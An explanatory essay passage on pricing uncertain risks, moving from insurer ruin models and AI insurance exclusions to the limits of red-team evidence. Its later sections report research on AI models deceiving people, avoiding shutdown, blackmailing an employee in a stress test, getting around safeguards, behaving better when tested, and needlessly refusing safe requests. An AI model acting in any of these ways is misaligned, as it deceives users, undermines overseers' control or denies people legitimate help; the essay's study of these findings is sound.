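Suppose a company that delivers medicines by drone has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost £1 million in compensation, so its expected loss is £20,000. An insurer agrees to pay for any accident in return for a premium of £28,000. Apart from the insurer's expenses, the results are:

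| | Year without an accident | Year with an accident | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | £28,000 | −£972,000 | £8,000 |
| Company that earns £50,000 before insurance | £22,000 | £22,000 | £22,000 |
| Company that earns £5 million before insurance | £4,972,000 | £4,972,000 | £4,972,000 |

The insurer does equally well from either company. If the drones turn out to save thousands of lives, it still receives £28,000.

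A customer's success matters to the insurer only as far as it changes claims or premiums. For example, a busy company flies more often and so has more accidents, and a policy that covers lost profits pays out more when profits are high.

This narrow view usually does no harm, because the customer decides whether to go ahead. If the drone company expected to earn only £15,000, it would refuse to pay the premium, and rightly, because the flights would not be worth the accidents. The premium puts a price on the expected losses, which the company can compare with benefits it knows better than the insurer does. This works only if the premium reflects the harm to everyone affected, including people on the ground who never bought a policy.

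The insurer does count its own gains. It would rather insure the drones for £28,000 than insure a far safer bookshop for £400 when the bookshop's expected loss is £500. *Ambiguity and insurance*, a working paper from the London School of Economics, models an insurer as maximising profit while keeping its chance of ruin within a limit. Such an insurer rejects policies that would breach the limit and chooses among the rest by expected profit.

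### The chance of ruin

The standard model of an insurer's ruin goes back to the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg, who published it in 1903. Premiums come in at a steady rate, claims arrive at random, and the insurer is bankrupt if its reserves ever fall below zero. If the sizes of claims follow an exponential distribution, in which small claims are common and very large ones are rare, the chance that the insurer is ever ruined is

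ψ(u) = (1 ÷ (1 + θ)) × exp(−θu ÷ ((1 + θ)μ)).

Here u is the insurer's starting reserves and μ is the average claim. The table measures reserves in average claims, so μ is 1. The loading, θ, is the fraction by which premiums exceed expected claims, so an insurer that expects claims of £100 and charges £110 has a loading of 10%. Chen (2024) derives the formula in *M11 Ruin probability and reinsurance*.

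| Loading | Chance of ruin with reserves of 20 | Chance of ruin with reserves of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 15% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 0.008% |

An insurer that has reserves of 20 and charges 10% more than its expected claims can reduce its chance of ruin from 15% to about 3% by charging 20% more instead. Doubling its reserves would have a similar effect. But as Fang notes in *MTH5126 Statistics for Insurance*, an insurer that charges only its expected claims is certain to be ruined eventually, however large its reserves. The chance of ruin therefore depends on what the insurer earns and can't be worked out from its claims alone.

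The number of claims per year does not appear in the formula. Premiums rise in proportion to expected claims, so an insurer with twice as many customers may go bankrupt sooner but is no more likely to do so in the end.

A larger gain can make an insurer safer, but the investment risks it takes to get that gain can also ruin it. Belkina, Konyukhova and Kurochkin (2015), in *Singular Problems for Integro-Differential Equations in Dynamic Insurance Models*, consider an insurer that keeps all its reserves in shares with an average return of a and a volatility of b, which measures how much the return varies. If 2a/b² is below 1, ruin is certain whatever loading the insurer adds to its premiums. With an average return of 5%, that happens once volatility exceeds about 32%.

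The formula assumes that the insurer knows its expected claims, and it is far too optimistic when claims have a heavy tail. An insurer of new technology may not know its expected claims, and its claims may also have a heavy tail.

### Charging more when probabilities are vague

An insurer with reserves of 20 and an intended loading of 20% might think claims are equally likely to run 10% above or 10% below its estimate. If they run above, its real loading is only about 9% and its chance of ruin is 17%, compared with 0.5% if they run below. Its average chance of ruin is about 9%, three times the 3% it would face if it were sure of its estimate. It would need a loading of about 27% to get back to 3%.

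An insurer has good reason to charge more when it is unsure, even if its estimate of claims is right on average. The extra premium protects it from ruin and doesn't mean it expects more claims.

In surveys, insurance professionals often add far more than this. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, report a survey in which 463 American actuaries priced imaginary risks. One was a warranty on 100,000 computer components, each costing $100 to repair. Each actuary set one premium supposing that the chance of a fault was well established, and another supposing that it was a best estimate about which experts disagreed. The faults were either independent or perfectly correlated, meaning that all the components would fail or none would. These are the median premiums per component:

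| Chance of a fault | Expected loss | Independent, known | Independent, vague | Correlated, known | Correlated, vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $1.05 | $2.00 | $1.22 | $11.11 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25.00 |

When faults were correlated and the best estimate of the chance of a fault was 1%, vagueness raised the premium about ninefold. The actuaries charged as if that chance were 11%. Only 14 to 22 actuaries priced each version, so the exact figures are unreliable, but vagueness raised the median premium in every row. The proportional increase was smallest for the most likely faults. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1989) had found the same pattern, and also that people dislike vague probabilities more when pricing insurance as firms than when buying it as consumers.

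Underwriters, who decide whether to sell a policy and at what price, behaved similarly. Kunreuther and colleagues asked them to insure the owner of an underground chemical tank against a 1% chance of a $1 million leak, an expected loss of $10,000. The average premium was equivalent to $17,500 when both the probability and the damage were well established, $27,000 when the probability was vague, and $32,300 when both were vague. The researchers told the underwriters to leave out expenses and profit, so even the lowest figure included a large allowance for risk.

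A later experiment found a smaller effect. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 American insurance professionals to price home cover against flood, hurricane or fire. Two modelling firms either agreed on a yearly probability of 1%, agreed only on a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%. The average premium was 25% higher when the firms agreed on the range than when they agreed on 1%, and 30% higher when they disagreed.

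Some of this increase may not be due to caution. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who gave both figures equal weight would expect 25% more claims than at 1%. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this by subtracting expected losses from the premiums, and still found an effect. But for a $100,000 loss, they subtract $1,125 in their accepted manuscript, rather than $1,250, which is 1.25% of the loss. Median one-year premiums rose by at least 50%, which averaging alone can't explain, so the insurers were probably cautious, but less so than the full increase suggests.

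Kunreuther and colleagues also note that caution can compound when an underwriter adds an allowance without knowing that the actuary has already added one. One actuary in their survey made the allowance explicit by multiplying an expected loss of $35,000 by 1.25 and labelling the multiplier "Conf factor". Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries should tell underwriters about such adjustments and that underwriters should record their own.

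### A best estimate with a separate margin

Under Solvency II, the European Union's rules for keeping insurers solvent, insurers must calculate what they owe as a best estimate of future payments plus a risk margin, and set that amount aside. *Calculation of technical provisions*, from the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, gives the legal definition of the best estimate as the probability-weighted average of future cash flows, adjusted for interest and based on realistic assumptions.

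This average differs from the most likely result. If an insurer has a 70% chance of paying €60 million, a 20% chance of paying €100 million and a 10% chance of paying €300 million, it will most likely pay €60 million. But its best estimate, ignoring interest, is 42 + 20 + 30 = €92 million.

The risk margin is the cost of holding spare capital until the claims are settled. The insurer needs enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If it has to hold €50 million in the first year, €30 million in the second and €10 million in the third, and the rules set the cost of capital at 6% a year, the margin is about €5.4 million. The insurer therefore sets aside about €97.4 million in total.

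The EU is now reducing the margin. According to Captive International, the rate falls from 6% to 4.75%, which would lower the margin in this example to about €4.3 million. EIOPA's *Final Report on RTS on simplified calculation of the risk margin* (2026) describes a further reduction for long-term liabilities. Forvis Mazars' *The Solvency II revision* reports that the changes apply by 30 January 2027. Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026) reports that the new regulation acknowledges officials had set the margin conservatively.

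People can reasonably disagree about whether policyholders will still have enough protection, but the insurer's best estimate stays at €92 million whatever the margin.

IFRS 17, the international accounting standard for insurance contracts, requires a similar separation in published accounts. Since 2023, insurers using it have had to report an unbiased, probability-weighted estimate of future cash flows separately from a "risk adjustment", the compensation they require for bearing uncertainty about the insured risks. They must also disclose the confidence level the adjustment corresponds to, so an investor can see whether one insurer has set aside enough for 75% of outcomes and another enough for 90%, even if both expect the same claims.

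### The dispute over prudence

Accountants used to handle uncertainty with "prudence", which an old maxim summarised as anticipating no profits but all losses. In 2010 the International Accounting Standards Board, which later issued IFRS 17, removed prudence from the general principles behind its standards because it conflicted with neutrality.

Prudence can mislead investors because too much caution in one year inflates reported profits in another. Suppose an insurer collects £110 million a year and expects to pay £100 million in claims. In the first year it sets aside £120 million for claims and reports a loss of £10 million. The claims cost £100 million as expected, so in the second year it releases the extra £20 million and reports a profit of £30 million instead of £10 million. If its business deteriorates in the second year, managers can use the release to hide this from investors.

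Critics, including some large British investors, replied that neutrality had made optimism easier. They argued that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks reported gains they might never collect and were slow to report losses on bad loans. Managers usually want good news to appear early, so the critics thought gains should require stronger evidence than losses. This resembles the argument that a pessimistic safety team can balance a company's optimism.

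In 2018 the board restored the word "prudence" but defined it as caution when making judgments under uncertainty, which does not allow companies to understate income or overstate liabilities. The board declined to require stronger evidence for gains than for losses as a general rule, although it accepted that particular standards might treat the two differently.

Under the accounting standard IFRS 17, an insurer that expects to lose money on a group of contracts must report the whole loss immediately, but it must spread an expected profit over the period of cover. This seems a better compromise than a biased estimate, because it gives managers less opportunity to announce profits early, and investors who know the rule can allow for it.

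### What insurers have done about AI

Many ordinary business insurance policies don't mention AI, so a claim involving AI might succeed even though nobody considered AI when setting the premium. Insurers call this "silent AI" cover. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an exclusion for almost any use of AI, intended for several kinds of liability policy. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

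*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November 2026. Erin Kenneally said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers were removing AI coverage from policies faster than they were adding it. Her company aims to give underwriters evidence for pricing AI risks, so she benefits if insurers worry about them, but Lucas describes the same trend.

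*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report that found insurers divided over AI coverage, with no clear standard. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover to major commercial policies, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions.

In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering policies that cover companies if their AI tools perform worse than expected. For example, a policy might pay for the resulting claims if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. This risk is easier to price than AI risk in general, because an insurer can test the chatbot before selling the policy.

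An exclusion can also be hard to apply. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage and notes that companies already use AI to draft marketing materials and screen job applicants. If software ranks an applicant low and a manager rejects her without reading her application, the company's insurer may argue that her discrimination claim arose from AI, and the company may answer that its manager made the decision.

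AI poses a particular risk to insurers because many of their customers may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 20 in a year is less than 1 in 500, so premiums of $12 million and reserves of $50 million are ample. But if a single flaw in a shared model would affect all the companies at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion and going bankrupt, even though its expected loss is still $10 million.

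### Imagining disasters before pricing them

An insurer can't estimate the probability of a disaster that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies only on past losses counts the first group and treats the rest as impossible.

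Their model comes from a US government programme that helps insurers bear losses from terrorism. Officials asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The scenario gave the street corner, time of day and wind direction, so insurers could check which insured buildings and workers were in the affected area.

Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this repeatedly for AI. A public or private agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. Underwriters estimate the catastrophe's probability over a given period and the losses it would cause, and revise their estimates as real events occur. The agency combines the estimates and publishes them with the story, then starts a new one.

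The simplest calculation adds up the expected yearly loss from each type of event. If past AI failures suggest losses of $10 million a year, and underwriters give a new scenario a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 billion in damage in any year, the scenario adds $20 million, for a total of $30 million. An analyst who used only the historical record would miss two-thirds of that total.

Writing out each step can also make people less alarmed. If a catastrophe requires four things to happen, and each has a 10% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 1 in 10,000. A reader who heard only the ending might have guessed much higher. Carpenter and colleagues expect their method to restrain excessive pessimism, but the experiments on "unpacking" suggest that detailed stories could have the opposite effect. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the people who write the stories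 independent of those who estimate the probabilities, which seems wise because people in the debating experiments came to believe the cases they prepared.

The Atlanta exercise is a better precedent for estimating losses than for estimating probabilities. Insurers mainly estimated how much they would lose, and the chance of a bomb at that exact corner and time is practically zero. A useful estimate must cover a wider class of similar attacks, and somebody has to decide which attacks belong to it. If one scenario describes an AI-assisted attack on a power grid and another describes a blackout caused by such an attack, adding the two figures counts some losses twice. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that the categories must not overlap.

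The pricing surveys suggest that underwriters who dislike vague probabilities may add a large allowance to any figure they give for an unprecedented disaster. The agency should therefore also ask them for a best estimate and a separate margin, as Solvency II requires. The total would still leave out any disaster that nobody had imagined.

### What a refusal to insure shows

People may take insurers' refusal to cover a technology as expert evidence that it is too dangerous, and sometimes they are right to. For example, an insurer that has studied a factory's accident record and refuses to cover it at any reasonable price probably expects many claims.

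But insurers also refuse coverage for reasons that have little to do with the expected harm. Six of the actuaries surveyed by Kunreuther and colleagues said they would not insure the risks at all, and all six had received questionnaires with vague probabilities. Reinsurers, who insure insurers, said in interviews that they would probably charge more if experts disagreed about a probability. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected they lacked some important fact, because a customer who knew that fact could take advantage of them.

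An insurer's refusal to cover a new technology is good evidence of danger only if insurers refuse dangerous technologies much more often than safe ones. If they refuse 80% of dangerous technologies and 60% of safe ones, someone who had thought danger and safety equally likely should raise her probability of danger from 50% to only about 57% after a refusal.

Underground fuel and chemical tanks are an example. Around 1990, American officials estimated that at least a quarter of them were leaking, and few insurers would cover them. Without inspections, insurers couldn't tell which tanks were sound. An inspection cost about $1,000, while cleaning up a leak could cost from $7,500 to more than $1 million. The insurers' refusals were a good reason to inspect the tanks, but they did not show that the country should stop storing fuel underground. Several states set up funds to cover the owners, partly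 with money from fuel taxes.

An insurer that refuses coverage because of a real danger still leaves out the benefits to its customers. In the example of the 1,000 companies that share an AI model, the insurer might refuse because a $1 billion claim would bankrupt it. If the model saves those companies $200 million a year, the expected benefit is 20 times the expected loss, and a national government could absorb the $1 billion loss. The government might still refuse to let so many companies use one model, but it would need to consider both the savings and the people who would suffer the loss.

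In 1957, private insurers in the United States would provide only $60 million of liability cover for a nuclear accident, while a government study estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which promised another $500 million of public money and limited total liability to the combined $560 million. Congress wanted the electricity and a nuclear industry, which were no concern of the insurers.

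Critics of the act call it a subsidy, and they are partly right. If a company can't buy insurance and couldn't pay for a disaster itself, the loss falls on the disaster's victims or on taxpayers, so the company's own calculation will make the project look better than it is. A refusal to insure is therefore a good reason to ask who would bear the loss, even when it is weak evidence of how likely the loss is.

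An insurer's willingness to sell a policy doesn't prove that the insured activity is safe. An insurer whose policy pays at most $10 million has no financial reason to distinguish between a $10 million accident and a $10 billion one. It could also sell unlimited cover against human extinction for a dollar without risking a loss, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

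## What red teams can and cannot tell a decision-maker

A new plan or AI system has no track record from which to estimate its risks, but an organisation can ask a red team to attack it and see what breaks. The decision-maker who receives the results can easily misread them, whether the team found many flaws or none.

### Why a group argues only against a plan

The person who must approve a plan has usually heard the case for it from the people who wrote it. Their colleagues may have doubts but keep quiet, especially if a senior manager likes the plan. Telling a few people to argue against it gives them permission to speak and makes it harder to accuse them of disloyalty.

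For centuries, starting in 1587, the Catholic Church had an official, popularly known as the devil's advocate, whose job was to argue against making a candidate a saint, even if he privately thought the candidate deserved it.

In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk pooled laboratory experiments on assigned critics and found that people made better decisions when they received a devil's advocate's critique along with an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research also found a benefit from "dialectical inquiry", in which the critic also argues for a rival plan. These comparisons show that some criticism is better than none, but not that a one-sided critique is better than a balanced review.

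The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which people discussed a compensation case with what they believed were other group members, though the experimenters had written all of those members' arguments. Each participant learned that two others also favoured a low payment. In some groups, another member argued for a high payment. Some participants believed he was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate.

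Participants heard identical arguments from either a devil's advocate or a sincere dissenter. Those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view, while sincere dissent did more to make people reconsider.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared the number and quality of solutions that groups produced with a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter was more useful, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate privately agreed with the assigned position. An interview in Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, suggests that this is because people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

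An organisation may learn more from an employee who already distrusts a plan than from one assigned to attack it. But if it picks critics because they are pessimistic, it learns nothing new about the plan from their pessimism and has to look at the evidence they bring.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

A "premortem" avoids the need for a lone critic. The leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed badly and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method, cited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington to support it. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen.

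Collins points out in *The premortem* that Klein described this as a 30% improvement in *correctly* identifying reasons. Mitchell and her colleagues had counted the reasons but not assessed how good they were.

In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 students to evaluate a university's plan for a swine flu lockdown. A premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing only its disadvantages or listing both its advantages and disadvantages. After the students suggested improvements, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

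Lower confidence is useful only if people were too confident. If a plan has a 90% chance of working and a premortem lowers the team's estimate from 90% to 70%, the estimate has become less accurate. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, asked some students to imagine that a plan had failed and others to imagine that it had succeeded. Only those who imagined failure changed their confidence reliably more than a control group, so the study found no equally strong optimistic exercise. The experiment had 53 participants and did not test whose confidence was more accurate.

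There is better evidence that premortems help people find risks. In a 2016 experiment that Collins describes, 101 programme managers and engineers worked in teams on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Experts judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both original and plausible than teams that brainstormed. The premortem teams also found some risks that the planners of the real project had missed.

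Finding risks doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams making video games. Each team thought of about 18 reasons its game might fail. Too much complexity was a common reason, but few teams simplified their games.

### Team B

In 1976 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) let outside experts challenge its estimates of Soviet military strength using the same secret evidence. A board of presidential advisers thought the agency was complacent, and its director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to the exercise. Two groups examined air defences and missile accuracy. A third, the best known and usually called Team B, examined Soviet strategic aims under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. The organisers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of those aims than the CIA did.

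Team B made a useful criticism of the CIA's methods. It argued that analysts counted weapons carefully but assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. It also made alarming estimates. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was about 235. It found no sign that the Soviet navy had a working system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, yet suggested that the navy might have one that Americans had not noticed.

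This suggestion reverses the effect of the evidence. If seeing such a system would raise the probability that one exists, not seeing one must lower it, though only slightly if the system would be easy to hide.

The CIA's next official estimate was gloomier than the one before, and Team B's conclusions reached the newspapers by the end of the year. Several Team B members campaigned against arms control, and some later worked for President Reagan, who greatly increased military spending. It is hard to say how much Team B contributed to that increase, since the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 also hardened American opinion.

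Pipes later defended the exercise by arguing that his team's task was to judge Soviet intentions rather than count weapons. The CIA had underestimated the growth of Soviet missile forces in the 1960s, and Warsaw Pact war plans made public after the Cold War included heavy use of nuclear weapons. These are good reasons to have commissioned a review, but the plans are weak evidence that Soviet leaders wanted to start a war. In 1989 the CIA found that its estimates since the mid-1970s had exaggerated how fast Soviet forces would modernise. On that point, the estimates that Team B considered complacent were already too pessimistic.

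A Senate committee that reviewed the episode in 1978 supported the idea of competing analyses but criticised Team B's narrow range of opinion. Nobody had appointed a group to argue that the Soviet Union was weaker than the CIA thought. Policymakers could reasonably use a team selected for its pessimism to identify weaknesses in the official estimate, but they had little reason to adopt that team's own estimate.

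### What finding nothing shows

When a red team finds nothing, that is evidence that the plan is sound, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the team was to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose 20 out of 100 similar plans have a serious flaw, and a red team would find it 70% of the time. The team will find 14 of the flaws and miss 6. It will also find nothing in the 80 sound plans, assuming it raises no false alarms. If it reports nothing, the probability of a flaw therefore falls from 20% to 6 ÷ 86, or about 7%.

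| Chance that the team finds a flaw if there is one | Probability of a flaw if it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 70% | 7% |
| 95% | 1% |

If a second team with the same 70% chance also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2%, provided the two teams' misses are independent. If the teams have the same training and overlook the same things, the probability stays near 7%.

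Whether 7% is low enough depends on the benefits. Suppose the flaw would cause a loss of 1,000 and the plan would bring a benefit of 100. Before the test, the expected loss was 200, so the decision-maker should have refused. After the test, it is 70, so she should go ahead. If the benefit were only 50, she should still refuse, even though the red team's report would be the same.

To use this calculation, she needs to know how often the team finds flaws that exist. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends measuring this on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Laboratories often build such models, but Kaur finds almost none report how often their tests detect the ability. Even a measured rate may be too high if the model being tested behaves better when it detects a test.

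Unlike red teaming, random testing can put an upper limit on how often a system fails. If a system fails 1% of the time, the chance that it passes 300 random trials in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Someone who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

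This is an upper limit on the failure rate, not a best estimate, and it may not be reassuring. A system that handles a million requests a day and fails 1% of the time will fail 10,000 times a day. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The largest of the eight AI safety test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 tests. A model that fails once in 10,000 times would pass a set of 520 tests without a failure about 95% of the time.

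Test questions that resemble each other also provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. If 300 questions come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, they provide about as much evidence as 158 independent questions. The limit then rises to about 2%.

Kaur also works out how much testing a decision requires. A regulator should demand more evidence if releasing an unsafe model would be much worse than delaying a safe one. Suppose the regulator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, and accepts only the lower rate. She needs about 915 trials without a failure if a wrong release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and about 458 if it would be 10 times as bad. The harm from a delay includes the benefits forgone, so she needs to know something about those benefits even to decide how many tests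 to require.

### Why an attack success rate is not a rate of harm

The rule of three applies only if testers choose their trials at random from the situations a system will face. Red teams choose situations in which they expect the system to fail. If a team succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, it doesn't follow that 30% of users will come to harm, since most users aren't attacking the system. If a team fails in all 300 of its attempts, a more skilled or persistent attacker might still succeed.

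Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test requests with about 9,000 real questions people had asked chatbots. By one measure, the test requests were about three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. This shows the tests don't represent ordinary use, though they may still resemble real attackers' requests.

An attack's success rate depends on how researchers count successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another. The 89% came from choosing the most promising of 392 answers to each request, and the 31% from a single answer. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that the first method was better.

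Some requests in these tests are also harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break the developer's rules for only one of the ten requests about politics, but a helpful answer to any of the other nine could still count as a successful attack.

Researchers often use another AI system to judge whether an answer is harmful, and its mistakes matter most when harm is rare. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of the harmful answers and 5% of the harmless ones. The reported rate will be

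0.9 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% ≈ 5.9%,

almost six times the true rate, and about 85% of the flagged answers will be harmless.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated judges the same answers from two of Meta's older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. These are the results from the two judges that disagreed most, and from a human reader:

| Judge | Llama 2 answers judged harmful | Llama 3 answers judged harmful |
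|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human reader | 4.2% | 5.0% |

A researcher might conclude that Llama 3 was safer if they used the HarmBench classifier, but more dangerous if they used OpenAI Moderation. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the human reader did not consider harmful, and 32 of them appear to have been refusals. Many of these refusals mentioned bombs or weapons. The human reader was one of the researchers, so her labels may also be wrong.

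A red team's results also depend on its instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) simulated 22,500 attacks, giving the same attacking AI system different instructions, and found that features of the instructions predicted how often the attacks succeeded. A reader comparing two reports therefore needs to know what each team was trying to find, as well as how many attempts it made.

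A high success rate may also reveal little about which models are safe. Suppose an attack works on 90% of unsafe models but also on 85% of acceptable ones. If it works on a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe barely rise. If the attack worked on only 10% of acceptable models, a success would multiply those odds by nine.

### The dispute over AI "scheming"

A red team can also draw too strong a conclusion from a real result. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) make this criticism of research on AI "scheming". They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They say they take the danger seriously and want better evidence about it.

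They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but did not check how often apes produced such combinations by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between the chimpanzee Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

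Summerfield and colleagues argue that many studies of scheming rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe their results in exaggerated terms. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit into helping it pass a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

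Controls matter because a model may be confused by conflicting instructions. In some studies, researchers tell a model to finish a task and also to shut down, and report that it sometimes avoids shutting down. Summerfield and colleagues propose a harmless comparison, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and then giving it information that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, its inconsistency about shutdown is poor evidence that it wants to survive.

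They also criticise a study in which Anthropic placed models in a fictional company, where some blackmailed an employee after reading emails about his affair. The scenario put strong pressure on the models and left them no other way to achieve their goal. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, a member of Anthropic's alignment team said that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". That is a legitimate aim for a demonstration, but a policymaker who remembers the blackmail and forgets the scenario will overestimate how often models blackmail people.

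Defenders of such work reply that Anthropic openly presented the study as a stress test. One example is enough to refute a claim that a model never behaves in some way, even without a control group. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise accept red-team results as "existence proof" even when the success rates mean little. Summerfield and colleagues answer that researchers still need to repeat an observation to learn whether it reflects a lasting tendency or a fluke. In their comparison, a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or may have made one mistake.

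Both sides are right about different questions. One case of blackmail is enough for an engineer to start making repairs, but like any list of failures, it doesn't tell an official how often the problem will happen in real use.

Summerfield and colleagues reject the argument that the stakes are high enough to justify accepting weaker evidence. They say it invites groupthink and damages the field's credibility. Researchers can instead report their best estimate and leave the caution to officials, as Nichols and Zeckhauser advised for other risks.

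In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for scheming outside the laboratory by searching more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X. They found 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, including AI systems that lied to users or got around safeguards. The number of incidents per month rose almost fivefold, while posts discussing scheming rose by only 70%.

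Transcripts that people have posted of their own conversations are a good answer to the objection that AI systems scheme only in contrived experiments. The attack by OpenAI's agents that helped persuade Amodei to call for slower progress was also real. But the transcripts don't show how common scheming is, because people are much more likely to post a conversation in which an AI system lied than one in which it did as they asked. In some incidents, the AI system disobeyed openly, which the researchers count as related to scheming but not as scheming.

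*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates 19 studies of behaviour that could lead to people losing control of AI. It rates the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. No study scored highly on whether its results would apply in real use. The studies covered models released up to mid-2025, so the rating is of little use for judging the much more capable models of 2026. A fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities might itself be too dangerous to run, so a regulator who insists on one before acting may never act.

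### The model that refuses everything

If a test counts only harmful answers, a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score, even though it won't explain a prescription or correct a pupil's essay. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only three also measured how useful the models were.

Researchers can correct for this by adding harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. XSTest, published in 2023 by Paul Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones. One safe request is about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A model that refuses every request containing the word "kill" will do well on the unsafe requests but badly on the safe ones.

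When Röttger and colleagues tested Llama 2 with Meta's standard safety instructions, it refused 38% of the safe requests outright and partly refused another 22%. Without those instructions, it refused 14% outright. OR-Bench, a larger test from 2024, found that models that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too. Developers have since paid more attention to needless refusals, and Anthropic's 2025 report on its Claude 4 models gave rates for both these and harmful answers.

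Llama 2 refused 38% of the requests that Röttger and colleagues had picked because they seemed likely to confuse models, just as a red team picks attacks that seem likely to work. The figure therefore doesn't show how often ordinary users meet needless refusals. To learn that, a developer would have to examine a random sample of real conversations. Counting refusals also leaves out what each answer would have been worth, so refusing a question about a child's fever counts the same as refusing to tell a joke.

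A decision-maker who has both rates can still make a better choice than one who has only the first. Suppose that two models perform as follows in real use:

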